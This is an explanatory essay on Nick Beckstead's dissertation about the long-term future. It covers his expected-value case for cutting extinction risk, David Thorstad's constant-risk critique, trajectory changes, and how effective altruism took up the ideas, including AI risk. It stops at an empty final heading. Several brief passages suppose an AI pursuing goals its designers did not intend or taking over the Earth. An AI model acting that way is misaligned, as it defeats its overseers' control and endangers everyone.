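# Nick Beckstead's "On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future"

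## The argument, and the case of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead argues that what matters most, in terms of good and bad consequences for the world as a whole, is the path our descendants follow over the coming millions of years or longer. Beckstead submitted the work to Rutgers University in May 2013 as a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, directed by the moral philosopher Larry Temkin.

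The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known earlier version of the idea at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw a far bigger one between the two wars. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion, so a war that kills everyone also destroys nearly all the history humanity might have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. He holds that anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind should put lowering this risk first. Beckstead adopts the definition and much of the reasoning, but his conclusion is wider because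 he thinks smaller lasting changes in the course of history could also matter a great deal.

### The thesis and its limits

Beckstead states his thesis in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He sets out a five-step argument on the first two pages and spends most of the dissertation defending the steps.

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
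2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the things humanity could do would, in expectation, shift the path of its descendants by a "not-ridiculously-small" amount.
4. If the future is worth that much and humanity can shift it by that much, then from a global perspective what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for that path.
5. So that is what matters most.

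The odd phrase in step 3 has a size. Making the future one millionth better, in expectation, is enough to qualify.

The claim is narrower than the title suggests. "Important" and "best" refer only to consequences, so Beckstead leaves open who has a duty to future generations, how much the present generation must sacrifice, and how any of this weighs against justice or special obligations. "From a global perspective" refers to priorities for the world in general, which may differ a lot from what a particular person should do. He also does not recommend that everybody think about the far future all day. A financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade, and altruists may likewise do more good by following simple rules. "Humanity" covers any valuable successors, whatever their species. On page 3 he writes, "I don't have great confidence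 in my thesis", but he wants readers to conclude that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

### One cured child, three kinds of benefit

Suppose someone cures a child's blindness. The child's life gets better, which Beckstead calls a proximate benefit, meaning one that is fairly short-run and fairly predictable. But the parents also get time back, the school spends less on special teaching, and the child grows up to be a more productive worker. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these ripple effects, and he thinks it arguable that they far outweigh the benefit to the child if they continue long enough.

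Many ripple effects speed up development. A country's economy grows slightly faster or an invention arrives slightly sooner, and the world moves more quickly along the path it was already on. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in the path itself. Beckstead suggests picturing the world's development as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness or overall value over time. Speeding up development slides the curves to the left, while a trajectory change alters their shape. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme example of a trajectory change, because the catastrophe would have ended the curves or permanently flattened them.

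Beckstead thinks humanity could realistically speed up its technological and moral progress in this period by decades at best. He needs a way to compare that speedup, and the proximate benefits, with a small change in the chance that humanity has a future at all.

### Four assumptions that let him add up the future

In chapter 3, Beckstead divides history into long periods, such as centuries, scores each period by how well it goes, and adds up the scores. He describes this as a rough approximation for realistic cases and does not claim to have a complete theory of the value of populations. The method rests on four assumptions.

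Additionality is the principle that a period goes better if people exist in it, have good lives and live in a decently organised society than if nothing of value happens in it. Without this principle, an empty future might be no worse than a full one. Additionality is rejected by people who hold a strict person-affecting view, on which the interests of people who need never exist don't count.

Period Independence is the assumption that what a period contributes to the value of the whole does not depend on what happens in other periods. The values of periods can therefore be added, so a trillion equally good centuries are worth a trillion times as much as one. Beckstead accepts that earlier events cause later ones. He denies only that the value of a good century depends on how good other centuries are. He supports the assumption with a story. World leaders decide, mostly for the sake of future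 generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth the money. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by other people, who lived splendid lives in great numbers and now inhabit an unreachable region of spacetime. The leaders conclude that the system matters much less than they had thought, because the universe already contains so much value. This seems a silly reason to change the plan. Some critics would still want to count the overall shape of history, such as steady improvement or equality between ages. Beckstead answers that improvement probably favours a long future anyway, and that nobody can tell whether equality between ages would count for or against one.

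Under Temporal Impartiality, benefits and harms don't count for less in the total because they are further in the future. In Parfit's example, someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. The injury is the same in both cases, but a discount rate of 5% a year would make the earlier one count more than a hundred times as much, which Beckstead finds very implausible.

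Under Risk Neutrality, an uncertain prospect is worth exactly its expected value. The argument needs this assumption because any single project will very probably have little effect on the long-term prospects of civilization. It also implies that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can be worth more than a near-certainty of a smaller but still great one.

### Ten billion expected years

Beckstead estimates how long humanity might last, starting with the billion years for which the Earth should remain habitable. Whether humanity survives that long depends on decisions nobody can foresee, so he thinks it overconfident to put the chance below 1% or above 99%. He uses 1% as a deliberately low figure and believes the real chance is higher. If humanity does survive a billion years, its technology might well have allowed it to settle planets around other stars. Our supercluster has about ten trillion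 stars, some of which will burn for as long as 100 trillion years. He again assumes at least a 1% chance that humanity lasts 100 trillion years, given that it survives the first billion.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 10,000, and one ten-thousandth of 100 trillion years is an expected future of 10 billion years, or 100 million centuries. (Page 58 misprints the 100 trillion as "10 trillion", which would yield only 1 billion years. Page 67 has the correct figure.) If those centuries go, on average, at least as well as the present one, the future is worth at least 100 million times as much as everything that happened in the last hundred years.

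Reducing the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a million would gain one millionth of 10 billion years, or 10,000 expected years. For comparison, Beckstead imagines ordinary good works succeeding so dramatically that this whole century goes twice as well as it otherwise would. That would add the value of one extra century, a hundredth of what the reduction in risk adds.

He also thinks humanity could collectively achieve a cut of that size. Governments have reduced their nuclear arsenals, astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, and health agencies watch for pandemics. All of this work could go further. The comparison leaves out the ripple effects of the ordinary good works, which might also change the risk of catastrophe.

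The result depends heavily on the two guesses of 1%. If the chance of surviving a billion years stays at 1% but the chance of then reaching 100 trillion years falls to one in 10,000, the expected future is about 110 million years. The cut in risk is then worth about 110 years, roughly the same as doubling the century. If the 100-trillion-year future is ruled out entirely, a 1% chance of a billion years still gives 10 million expected years, which makes the cut worth ten years. If the billion-year chance is one in a million and the other stays at 1%, the cut is worth one year. If both chances are 10%, it is worth a million years. Beckstead's cautious figures therefore make the cut worth 100 times as much as doubling the century, and the two are equal when the joint chance of reaching 100 trillion years is about one in a million.

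### If the risk never falls

The calculation assumes that if humanity survives this century's dangers, it has a real chance of surviving all the later ones. David Thorstad challenges this assumption in his critique of the case for reducing existential risk, *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023). He accepts expected-value reasoning and counts future lives in full, but asks what happens if the risk stays high.

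Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century from now on. It survives this century with probability 0.8, the next as well with probability 0.64, a third with probability of about 0.51, and so on. These probabilities add up to four, so the expected future is four centuries long. If this century's risk were eliminated, the series would become 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which adds up to five. Eliminating the risk for a century therefore adds only one century to the expected future, because the 20% risk returns in the next.

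If the risk of extinction is a constant *r* per century and each century has value *v*, the future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Subtracting *f* from this century's risk, which must be at least *f*, is worth *fv*/*r*. The table applies this formula to Beckstead's one-in-a-million cut. A risk of one in 100 million is too small to cut by one in a million, so the bottom row assumes a higher risk this century that falls afterwards. The value of the cut then depends on the later risk.

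| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Worth of a one-in-a-million cut this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | about 4 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 5 weeks |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | 100 years |
| 1 in a million this century, 1 in 100 million in every later one | about 100 million | 10,000 years |

Beckstead's answer is in the bottom row. The top row is closer to what many people who worry about extinction believe about the present. Beckstead cites researchers who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century above 10%. Thorstad concludes that the more danger people expect in each century, the less they should expect to gain by making this century a little safer.

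Lasting a billion years means surviving ten million centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so requires a constant risk of less than about two in a million per century. By the same formula, Beckstead's 1% chance requires a risk of less than one in two million per century.

In the kind of economic model that *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends, a constant chance of death is enough to make a rational planner discount the future exponentially, and a constant chance of extinction has the same effect. Temporal Impartiality does not rule out this discount, because it comes from doubt about whether anyone will be around to benefit.

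Beckstead wrote before Thorstad's papers, but he gave reasons to expect the risk to fall. On page 57 he argues that once people live on many planets, only several independent disasters or a cosmological one could kill them all. On page 71 he adds that very effective surveillance technology and political institutions could also lower the risk. The page 71 passage is conditional, though. He reasons that if a long future is possible at all, it must be possible to reach a state in which the risk per century is extremely small. He gives no reason there to think humanity will reach that state.

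Thorstad takes this possibility seriously as the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now and will soon drop for good. In *High risk, low reward* he works out what the hypothesis would require. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1%, the action is worth 16 centuries. If the peril lasts fifty centuries, the action is worth a tenth of a century. Similarly, someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death should spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts one weekend, but might as well enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

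The drop in risk also has to be enormous. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and only 0.01% per century after that, the same model values Beckstead's much smaller cut at about ten months. For that cut to equal a doubled century, the later risk has to fall below roughly one in a million per century.

Thorstad doubts that settling other planets would bring the required drop in risk soon enough. Spreading out protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but people who give high estimates of the risk worry mainly about engineered pandemics and misaligned artificial intelligence. A few colonists on Mars would not survive long against an AI that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are millennia away, so the period of high risk would not be short. He is no more hopeful about institutions. Several countries already hold more than 5%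 of the world's population, so uniting everyone under one government would make existential safety at most about twenty times more important to the body in charge, a factor far short of the required drop in risk.

Rendall (2024) disputes the point about planets in *Space settlement and the time of perils* and the constant rate itself in a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He argues that some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist, while others may be transitions that humanity goes through once. Superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but if people survive its arrival, the danger may not persist, and a benign system might suppress the other risks. (Thorstad mentions this last possibility in a footnote and sets it aside as too large for his paper.) Rendall would put the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or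 10%, and he quotes Beckstead's remark about overconfidence in support. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, he replied that it was "just my subjective judgement".

That is weak support for a specific number, but the underlying point about uncertainty is strong. Someone could be 99.99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and give the remaining 0.01% to the hypothesis that humanity will be safe for 100 trillion years if it survives this century. Even with a 20% risk of extinction this century, that person's expected future for humanity is about 8 billion years, close to Beckstead's 10 billion, and nearly all of it comes from the hypothesis they think is almost certainly false. Thorstad's constant-risk formula therefore undermines Beckstead's argument only for a reader who is extremely confident that the risk will never fall close to zero. For the comparison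 with a doubled century, that reader would have to give the very long future less than about a one-in-a-million chance.

Thorstad objects to this kind of argument in the tenth part of *Epistemics*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism. He says that strong and initially implausible claims need extensive argument before we assign them a nontrivial probability, and that anyone can keep naming more high-stakes possibilities, just as critics of Pascal's Wager can keep naming more gods. The objection applies directly to Beckstead's method, because he gets his 1% by saying that a lower figure would be overconfident and gives little positive evidence for it. However, the objection doesn't establish the right figure, and a sceptic who wants one well below a millionth also needs to argue for it.

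Another reply accepts that the risk stays high but argues that the remaining time could be more valuable. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, suggests that very advanced technology might create vast amounts of welfare quickly, before extinction. Thorstad's own models include growth in value. If the value of a century rises with the cube of the number of centuries elapsed, as it might for a civilization expanding through space in every direction, a one-in-a-million cut at 20% risk per century is still worth less than four months of the present century. Exponential growth of 25% or more per century would make the expected value infinite despite the risk, but Thorstad thinks it implausible that such growth could continue indefinitely.

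Thorstad's more general strategy is what he calls "shedding zeros". In a podcast interview that a contributor quoted in the discussion under Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, he complains that longtermists, who make the long-term future a key moral priority, answer each objection by saying that their case would survive losing that many orders of magnitude. That may be true for one objection, but he doubts that it holds for all of them together. In Beckstead's cautious calculation, the value of cutting extinction risk exceeds that of a doubled century by two orders of magnitude, or by four if both guesses rise to 10%. Another contributor to the same discussion offered the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work as the standard longtermist answer. Tarsney finds the case robust for people willing to act on minuscule probabilities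 of astronomical payoffs, but concludes that for everyone else it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

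## Small lasting changes, and the choice between broad and targeted work

Bostrom bases a rule of thumb called Maxipok on his case for reducing existential risk. Under this rule, people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. Beckstead accepts much of the reasoning behind the rule but argues that the rule doesn't follow from it (pp. 69–70).

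The reasoning works because the future could be enormously valuable, and a 1% risk of losing all that value reduces its expected value by 1%. But a change that made every future century 1% worse would reduce it by the same amount, without causing any deaths. Beckstead thinks some lasting changes in values and social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better or worse. Preventing an existential catastrophe would do more good than one of these small improvements, but the small improvement may be much easier to bring about.

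Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign to reform some institution has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and that success would make the whole future one-thousandth better. The expected gain is one millionth of the value of the future, the same as from Beckstead's one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk, or about 10,000 expected years. The reform is worth slightly less than this, because people benefit from it only if humanity survives. If it costs a tenth as much as the cut in risk, it does about ten times as much good per dollar. Beckstead therefore prefers a more general rule, which is to produce positive trajectory changes and avoid negative ones.

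### Edison, the Constitution and early Christianity

Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up development, because somebody else would have invented one later. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of wheelbarrows and the printing press. One of his two main examples of a trajectory change is the US Constitution. The men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it still affects what the American government does. It is also hard to amend, which helps it last. His other main example is the rise of Christianity. Some religion might have come to dominate much of the world anyway, but it need not have had exactly the same moral teachings, so he counts Jesus's death and Paul's letters as trajectory changes.

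Beckstead accepts the objection that later generations can usually fix what we get wrong, but he gives two exceptions. If values change, later people may not think anything needs fixing. And if a convention becomes entrenched, as the QWERTY keyboard did, replacing it may take more effort than it is worth.

These examples are better evidence that history could have gone differently than that its accidents have lasting effects. Christianity is about 2,000 years old and the Constitution less than 250. If a change made life a tenth better for 2,000 years and then disappeared, it would be worth 200 years of ordinary history. That is twice the gain from doubling the value of this century, but only a fiftieth of the gain from the one-in-a-million cut. A small change has to last through much of the future to compete. Beckstead says he is interested in effects that persist far longer than the standard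 examples of path dependence, but human history is too short to contain an example of such an effect.

### Broad and targeted work

Beckstead places attempts to shape the far future on a spectrum. At the targeted end, people aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. At the broad end, they do something like improving education for talented young people and rely on unforeseeable ripple effects. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between. Bostrom has pointed out that maxipok doesn't favor either approach, because broad work may also be a good way to reduce existential risk.

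Beckstead takes broad work seriously because of small trajectory changes. Researchers can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one, but they can't make a similar list of small trajectory changes, because there are too many possibilities and few look important in advance. For example, nobody could have predicted the lasting influence of Jesus's life. The framers of the Constitution could tell that their decisions mattered, but it would still have been hard to say which specific measures would help the far future. Beckstead therefore suggests indirect approaches, such as improving science, the political system and children's moral upbringing.

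The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes Beckstead's thought experiment about someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, but becoming a teacher or resisting threats to science would leave later people better able to invent the telephone and use it well. The same page quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who imagines an Englishman of 1500 spending his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse to try to prevent the destruction of humanity.

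The philosopher Toby Ord replies that these comparisons may mislead, because most of the existential risk we now face comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. Unlike the Englishman, we know what many of the dangers are. Ord adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work, so even people who disagree about their merits should favour putting extra money into targeted work.

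In the dissertation, Beckstead leaves open whether broad or targeted work is better, because nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or how good they are. Someone who accepts his thesis but still judges charities by their proximate benefits is assuming that those ripple effects do more for the far future than the best targeted work. He thinks this assumption is wrong in some cases. For example, he believes that preventing suffering on factory farms does very little to shape the far future, so he now considers it much less important, relative to other causes, than he once did.

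### One year of faster progress

On pages 71 and 72, Beckstead tries to estimate one ripple effect of ordinary good works, which is that by speeding up development they might also shorten a dangerous period. For the sake of the estimate, he puts the chance that major nuclear powers will fight each other in the next century at 1%. If they do, he gives a 1% chance that the fighting becomes a large nuclear war, and if that happens, a 1% chance that humanity dies out. Together, these make the risk of extinction one in a million. He then supposes that if humanity got through the period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war would be 1% smaller. This would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, and that fraction of the 10 billion expected years is 100 years.

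A year of faster progress could therefore matter far more for its effect on extinction risk than for the progress itself. By the same arithmetic, ten years of faster progress would be worth 1,000 expected years, which is ten times the value of doubling this century but a tenth of the value of the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk.

Beckstead calls the calculation speculative and accepts that someone else might estimate that a year of faster progress would lead to a loss of 100 expected years. He only thinks that the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out.

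Beckstead told the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, that whether faster progress is good or bad depends on the kind of danger humanity faces. Some risks build up year by year. While countries hold large nuclear arsenals, every year brings some chance of war, so it helps to get through that stage quickly. Other risks come with reaching a new stage, such as the arrival of a dangerous technology. Hurrying doesn't avoid those, and it leaves less time to prepare. Beckstead guessed that faster progress is better on balance, partly because prosperous societies tend to be more peaceful, but he thought there were reasonable arguments on both sides.

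### How Beckstead's view changed

In July 2013, two months after submitting the dissertation, Beckstead gave a talk at a Centre for Effective Altruism event on how to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future. The dissertation had defined broad work as work that relies on unforeseeable effects. In the talk, he described broad work as improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges, and targeted work as preparing for particular pivotal ones. The later description makes broad work easier to study, because researchers can ask what that capacity consists of.

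He gave a tentative answer in an interview published four days later, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013). The factors he named were people's ability to cooperate, intelligence, tools, access to information and motives. He also suggested studying how well civilization coped with unprecedented challenges in the past, and which kinds of effort helped. He called the ideas in the talk very rough and very preliminary.

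By 2017 Beckstead had moved towards favouring targeted work. He told Wiblin that broad causes such as economic growth already have plenty of supporters. He had also become more confident that people can anticipate and prepare for some specific dangers, partly because he had watched the debate about AI develop. He still thought people should lean towards broad work if they doubt that anyone can plan for technologies that don't yet exist.

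### Effects that fade or that nobody can foresee

Both kinds of work depend on present actions having effects in the distant future that we can predict at least roughly. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) examines the objection that such effects may be almost impossible to predict. If so, the expected value of our options could depend mainly on short-term considerations, even though the far future is astronomically important. Forecasts tend to get worse the further ahead they reach, and in a complex system a tiny initial difference can become a huge one later.

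Tarsney models the problem partly as a chance that some later event will cancel the difference an action made. An institution might collapse, or other people might have carried out the same reform anyway. Suppose a reform is certain to make the world one-thousandth better, but each century there is a 1% chance that something cancels it. The reform lasts about 100 centuries on average, so it is worth ten years, a thousandth as much as the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk. (These numbers are illustrative, not Tarsney's.) Reducing extinction risk faces the same difficulty, because a later catastrophe could cancel the gain, as in Thorstad's model of a constant risk.

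The reply is that a small chance of permanence can make up for the fading. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the reform lasts as long as humanity does is by itself worth 10,000 expected years. But the argument then depends on a small chance of an enormous payoff, as Tarsney's own qualified support for longtermism does.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a different problem, which she calls cluelessness. Even helping someone across a road may change when other people meet and which children they have. Nobody has more reason to expect those effects to be good than bad, so they can cancel out in expectation. Cases are harder when people have real reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them.

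Beckstead's estimate for faster progress is one of the harder ones to judge. If a year of faster progress has a 60% chance of adding 100 expected years and a 40% chance of subtracting 100, it adds 20 years on average. If those probabilities are reversed, it subtracts 20. Without a good reason to choose between them, we don't know whether to speed progress up at all. Beckstead's point that the effects probably don't cancel out makes the choice matter more.

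Greaves still defends a focus on the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which she wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that the view follows from a broad range of empirical, moral and decision-theoretic assumptions. Ignoring the far future would not escape cluelessness, because buying bed nets also has ripple effects, whether or not the donor considers them. A more practical response is to look for improvements that are unlikely to backfire. Wiblin and Beckstead agreed that improving moral values is safer than speeding up growth, and Beckstead said much the same of greater wisdom and better forecasting. That makes some kinds of broad work more attractive, but it doesn't show that their effects would last.

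### The dispute over Maxipok since 2025

In *Introducing Better Futures* (August 2025), MacAskill argued that avoiding near-term catastrophe is not enough, because a surviving civilization could still fall far short of what is possible. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survivors would achieve, on average, a tenth of the best possible value. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while giving the survivors an ideal future would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times as large, but it may also be far harder to achieve. Beckstead's case for small trajectory changes rested on how easy they might be, which this comparison doesn't measure.

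MacAskill and Guive Assadi attack Maxipok directly in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. An action that changes these to *P*₁ and *K*₁ adds

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. In their example, forming a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but make civilization 5% less valuable forever. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5. Forming the world government would therefore do more harm than good, even though it would be the right choice under Maxipok.

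MacAskill and Assadi accept that, given some fairly harmless assumptions, Maxipok would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, whatever anyone did. They call the claim that likely futures divide this way Dichotomy. It comes from Bostrom's 2013 reply to Beckstead, where he said the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely scenarios divide into very good and very bad. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best path over time.

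MacAskill and Assadi doubt that civilizations would converge like this. An immortal dictator could learn what is morally good and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out. They also consider the idea that value has a ceiling, so that most pleasant futures come close to the maximum. The ceiling would have to be high enough that we haven't nearly reached it and low enough that most surviving civilizations will, and there seems to be no matching limit to how bad things can get. Alternatively, the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than most likely uses, which would make almost every other future nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space. The future could then have any value between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on how much the best-motivated groups controlled.

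The main addition since 2013 is an account of how small changes could last. Beckstead's examples were historical accidents whose importance was hard to see in advance. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes events, possibly within our lifetimes, that could make values, institutions or the distribution of power effectively permanent, such as the development of artificial general intelligence, the creation of a world government and the allocation of resources in space. If such events are coming, some small changes won't fade, and people can aim at them deliberately. MacAskill and Assadi suggest, for instance, a temporary ban on settling space and a rule that major treaties lapse unless governments reauthorise them. These proposals are much closer to targeted work than the better schooling and science that Beckstead recommended. Beckstead himself had moved in the same direction. Referring to a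 talk he gave in 2014, he recommended classing AI under long-term lock-in rather than global catastrophic risks. The prediction of lock-in still rests on arguments about future technology, because no human institution has lasted even ten thousand years.

Maxipok is easiest to defend as the rule of thumb that Bostrom proposed. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) called it a starting point that won't always give the right answer, and he mentioned less-than-drastic trajectory changes as a possible exception. His definition of existential catastrophe already includes being stuck forever in a drastically worse state, so the rule covers the worst kinds of lock-in. He had also warned Beckstead that weakening a principle makes it more likely to be true, but that a principle weakened to "do what is best" is useless. Preventing extinction is a comparatively clear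 goal, because extinction is permanent and people with very different moral views agree that it would be bad, whereas they disagree about which values a lasting institution should promote.

This is a good reason to start with existential risk, but it doesn't justify accepting the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, where the permanent loss is known and larger than the gain. How often real choices are like that depends partly on how many ways there are to improve the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney compare two views. One holds that there are many such ways, and that they determine the value of our options in nearly every decision. The other, which the standard arguments support, is more limited. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

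## What effective altruists took from it: AI risk, and lives in rich and poor countries

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Beckstead met several of its founders around 2009, before it had that name. He was a graduate student working on epistemology and had begun to doubt that his research would help anyone reason better. After reading a biography of Paul Farmer, a founder of the medical charity Partners in Health, he resolved to live up to his values and looked for people with similar aims. He told Wiblin that he then chose to write about Bostrom's argument on astronomical waste, which concerns the value lost if humanity settles space late or never. Many of its steps seemed debatable, and he thought he could clarify some.

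The dissertation was therefore a product of the early movement as well as an influence on it. Bostrom had already made the main point about the size of the future, so effective altruists could have reached similar conclusions without Beckstead.

### From the dissertation to strong longtermism

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, publicised the dissertation three months after Beckstead submitted it. 80,000 Hours' *How important are future generations?* (2013) repeats his two guesses of 1%, the 10 billion expected years and the one-in-a-million cut in risk, and sends readers to chapter 3 onwards for replies to objections. It adds an example of its own. If an asteroid had ended civilization in Roman times, about 100 million people would have died, but the world would also have lost the two thousand years of history since. (This was not an outside endorsement.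 Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours.)

The practical advice in 2013 was to do more research into which causes are best. 80,000 Hours thought Beckstead's point about smaller trajectory changes had made it unclear whether working directly against extinction was the best way to help the far future. Some effective altruists had thought it was, a position that Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had advanced. Beckstead's dissertation made the choice of cause seem more important, but it also weakened an existing argument for the kind of targeted work that later became the movement's best-known priority.

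80,000 Hours has since shifted its emphasis back towards extinction risk. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* says the main upshot of caring about future generations is that extinction risks are more urgent, and it puts AI first in a list of eight problem areas. It includes trajectory changes but expresses less confidence in efforts to bring them about. It also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asks how many people who tried to affect the long-term future succeeded, and how many founded institutions that outlived them but came to hold quite different values. Piper still supports work to prevent extinction because she thinks it is more tractable.

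Philosophers took up the general claim more than the practical suggestions. Beckstead published a short version of his case as a book chapter in 2019, and Greaves and Tarsney cite the chapter and the first three pages of the dissertation when they define strong longtermism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill name Bostrom's 2003 work and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents, and say that their own argument is more rigorous and follows from a much wider range of views.

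Greaves and MacAskill's thesis makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today. Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as starting a surprisingly long time after the decision, such as 100 years. Beckstead limited his thesis to priorities for the world as a whole, but Greaves and MacAskill also apply theirs to individuals who are choosing a career or deciding where to give money. They also defend a second version about what people ought to do, a question Beckstead had left aside.

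They replace Beckstead's imaginary doubled century with a real alternative, buying bed nets to prevent malaria. They estimate that nets save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion would save about 250,000 lives. In the smallest future they tabulate, humanity lasts another million years with 10 billion people in each century, or 100 trillion future lives. If surviving the present danger would secure that future, cutting the risk of extinction by 2.5 in a billion would save 250,000 lives in expectation. Beckstead's one-in-a-million cut would save 100 million, 400 times as many as the nets. A high extinction risk in later centuries would reduce this advantage, as Thorstad's model shows.

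The comparison leaves out the ripple effects of bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill accept that bed nets could also be the best way to help the far future. They think this is unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same charity were best by both standards.

### The further premises needed for AI

On page 4 of the dissertation, Beckstead lists threats that could destroy civilization in the next century. He mentions nuclear war, more advanced bioterrorism, severe climate change and "dangerous future technologies", but does not name AI.

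A reader who accepts Beckstead's thesis needs at least three more premises before making AI the top priority: that AI poses a large risk of existential catastrophe, that people can reduce that risk, and that the problem is neglected enough for extra effort to matter. When Wiblin asked him in 2017 which catastrophic risks most deserved extra people and money, Beckstead ranked them by much the same criteria. He then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had prioritized AI and biosecurity among these risks.

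Beckstead described two dangers from AI. A very powerful system might pursue a goal its designers did not intend, or it might do exactly what its users wanted and give a small group too much power. Each danger could make the other worse if people who feared a rival's power were also struggling to make their own systems safe. He thought effective altruists had concentrated on the technical problem and neglected the political problem of finding a way to proceed that the main companies and states would accept.

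The size of the risk is mostly a matter of judgement. Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, with AI the largest contributor. Beckstead said he had waited some time for a "secret argument" that AI was less important than it seemed, and had largely not heard one. The lack of one is some reason to take the risk seriously, but weak evidence for any particular probability, especially since many of the people he was talking to already shared the concern.

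Beckstead's argument doesn't require a probability as high as Ord's. If the risk from AI were only 1 in 1,000, a large programme of work that reduced it by a thousandth would cut extinction risk by one in a million. By Beckstead's figures, that is worth 10,000 expected years. The risk has to be large mainly to justify working on AI rather than on pandemics, nuclear war or better institutions, which might also affect the far future.

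Beckstead suggested asking whether a community, rather than one person, can reduce the risk from AI. One researcher may seem unlikely to change the outcome, but it is much less plausible that thousands of capable people working on the problem would achieve nothing. However, he admitted that it is harder to tell whether AI work is succeeding than it is with malaria eradication or asteroid detection. 80,000 Hours likewise points out that nobody can use a randomised trial to test ways of preventing the end of the world.

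The premise that a problem is neglected goes out of date fastest. In 2017 Beckstead thought Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic foundation funding work on either AI risk or biosecurity. That was a good reason to expect extra money to matter then, but it doesn't show that the next donation matters as much today. Someone who uses this premise now has to check current spending and which parts of the problem it leaves out.

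Preventing extinction does good only if the future is likely to be better than no future at all. Beckstead believes it is, because he thinks history has been worth it and human well-being has risen for centuries. But he calls this an open question (p. 11) and notes that Parfit, among others, wondered whether past suffering outweighs past good.

Even if all these premises are true, they don't settle whether AI should arrive sooner or later. Beckstead told Wiblin he thought that very powerful AI, if society succeeded in developing it, would solve many of the other risks to the future. He saw this as a reason to get it sooner, even though that would leave less time to prepare.

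Beckstead has influenced this work more directly as a funder. In 2017 he divided his time mainly between grants for biology and grants to support the effective altruism community, including its work on existential risk. He later oversaw Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, and then ran the FTX Future Fund until its team resigned in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The dissertation's role in this is hard to judge, because he attributed his growing interest in AI mainly to following the debate about it.

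### Saving people who are already alive

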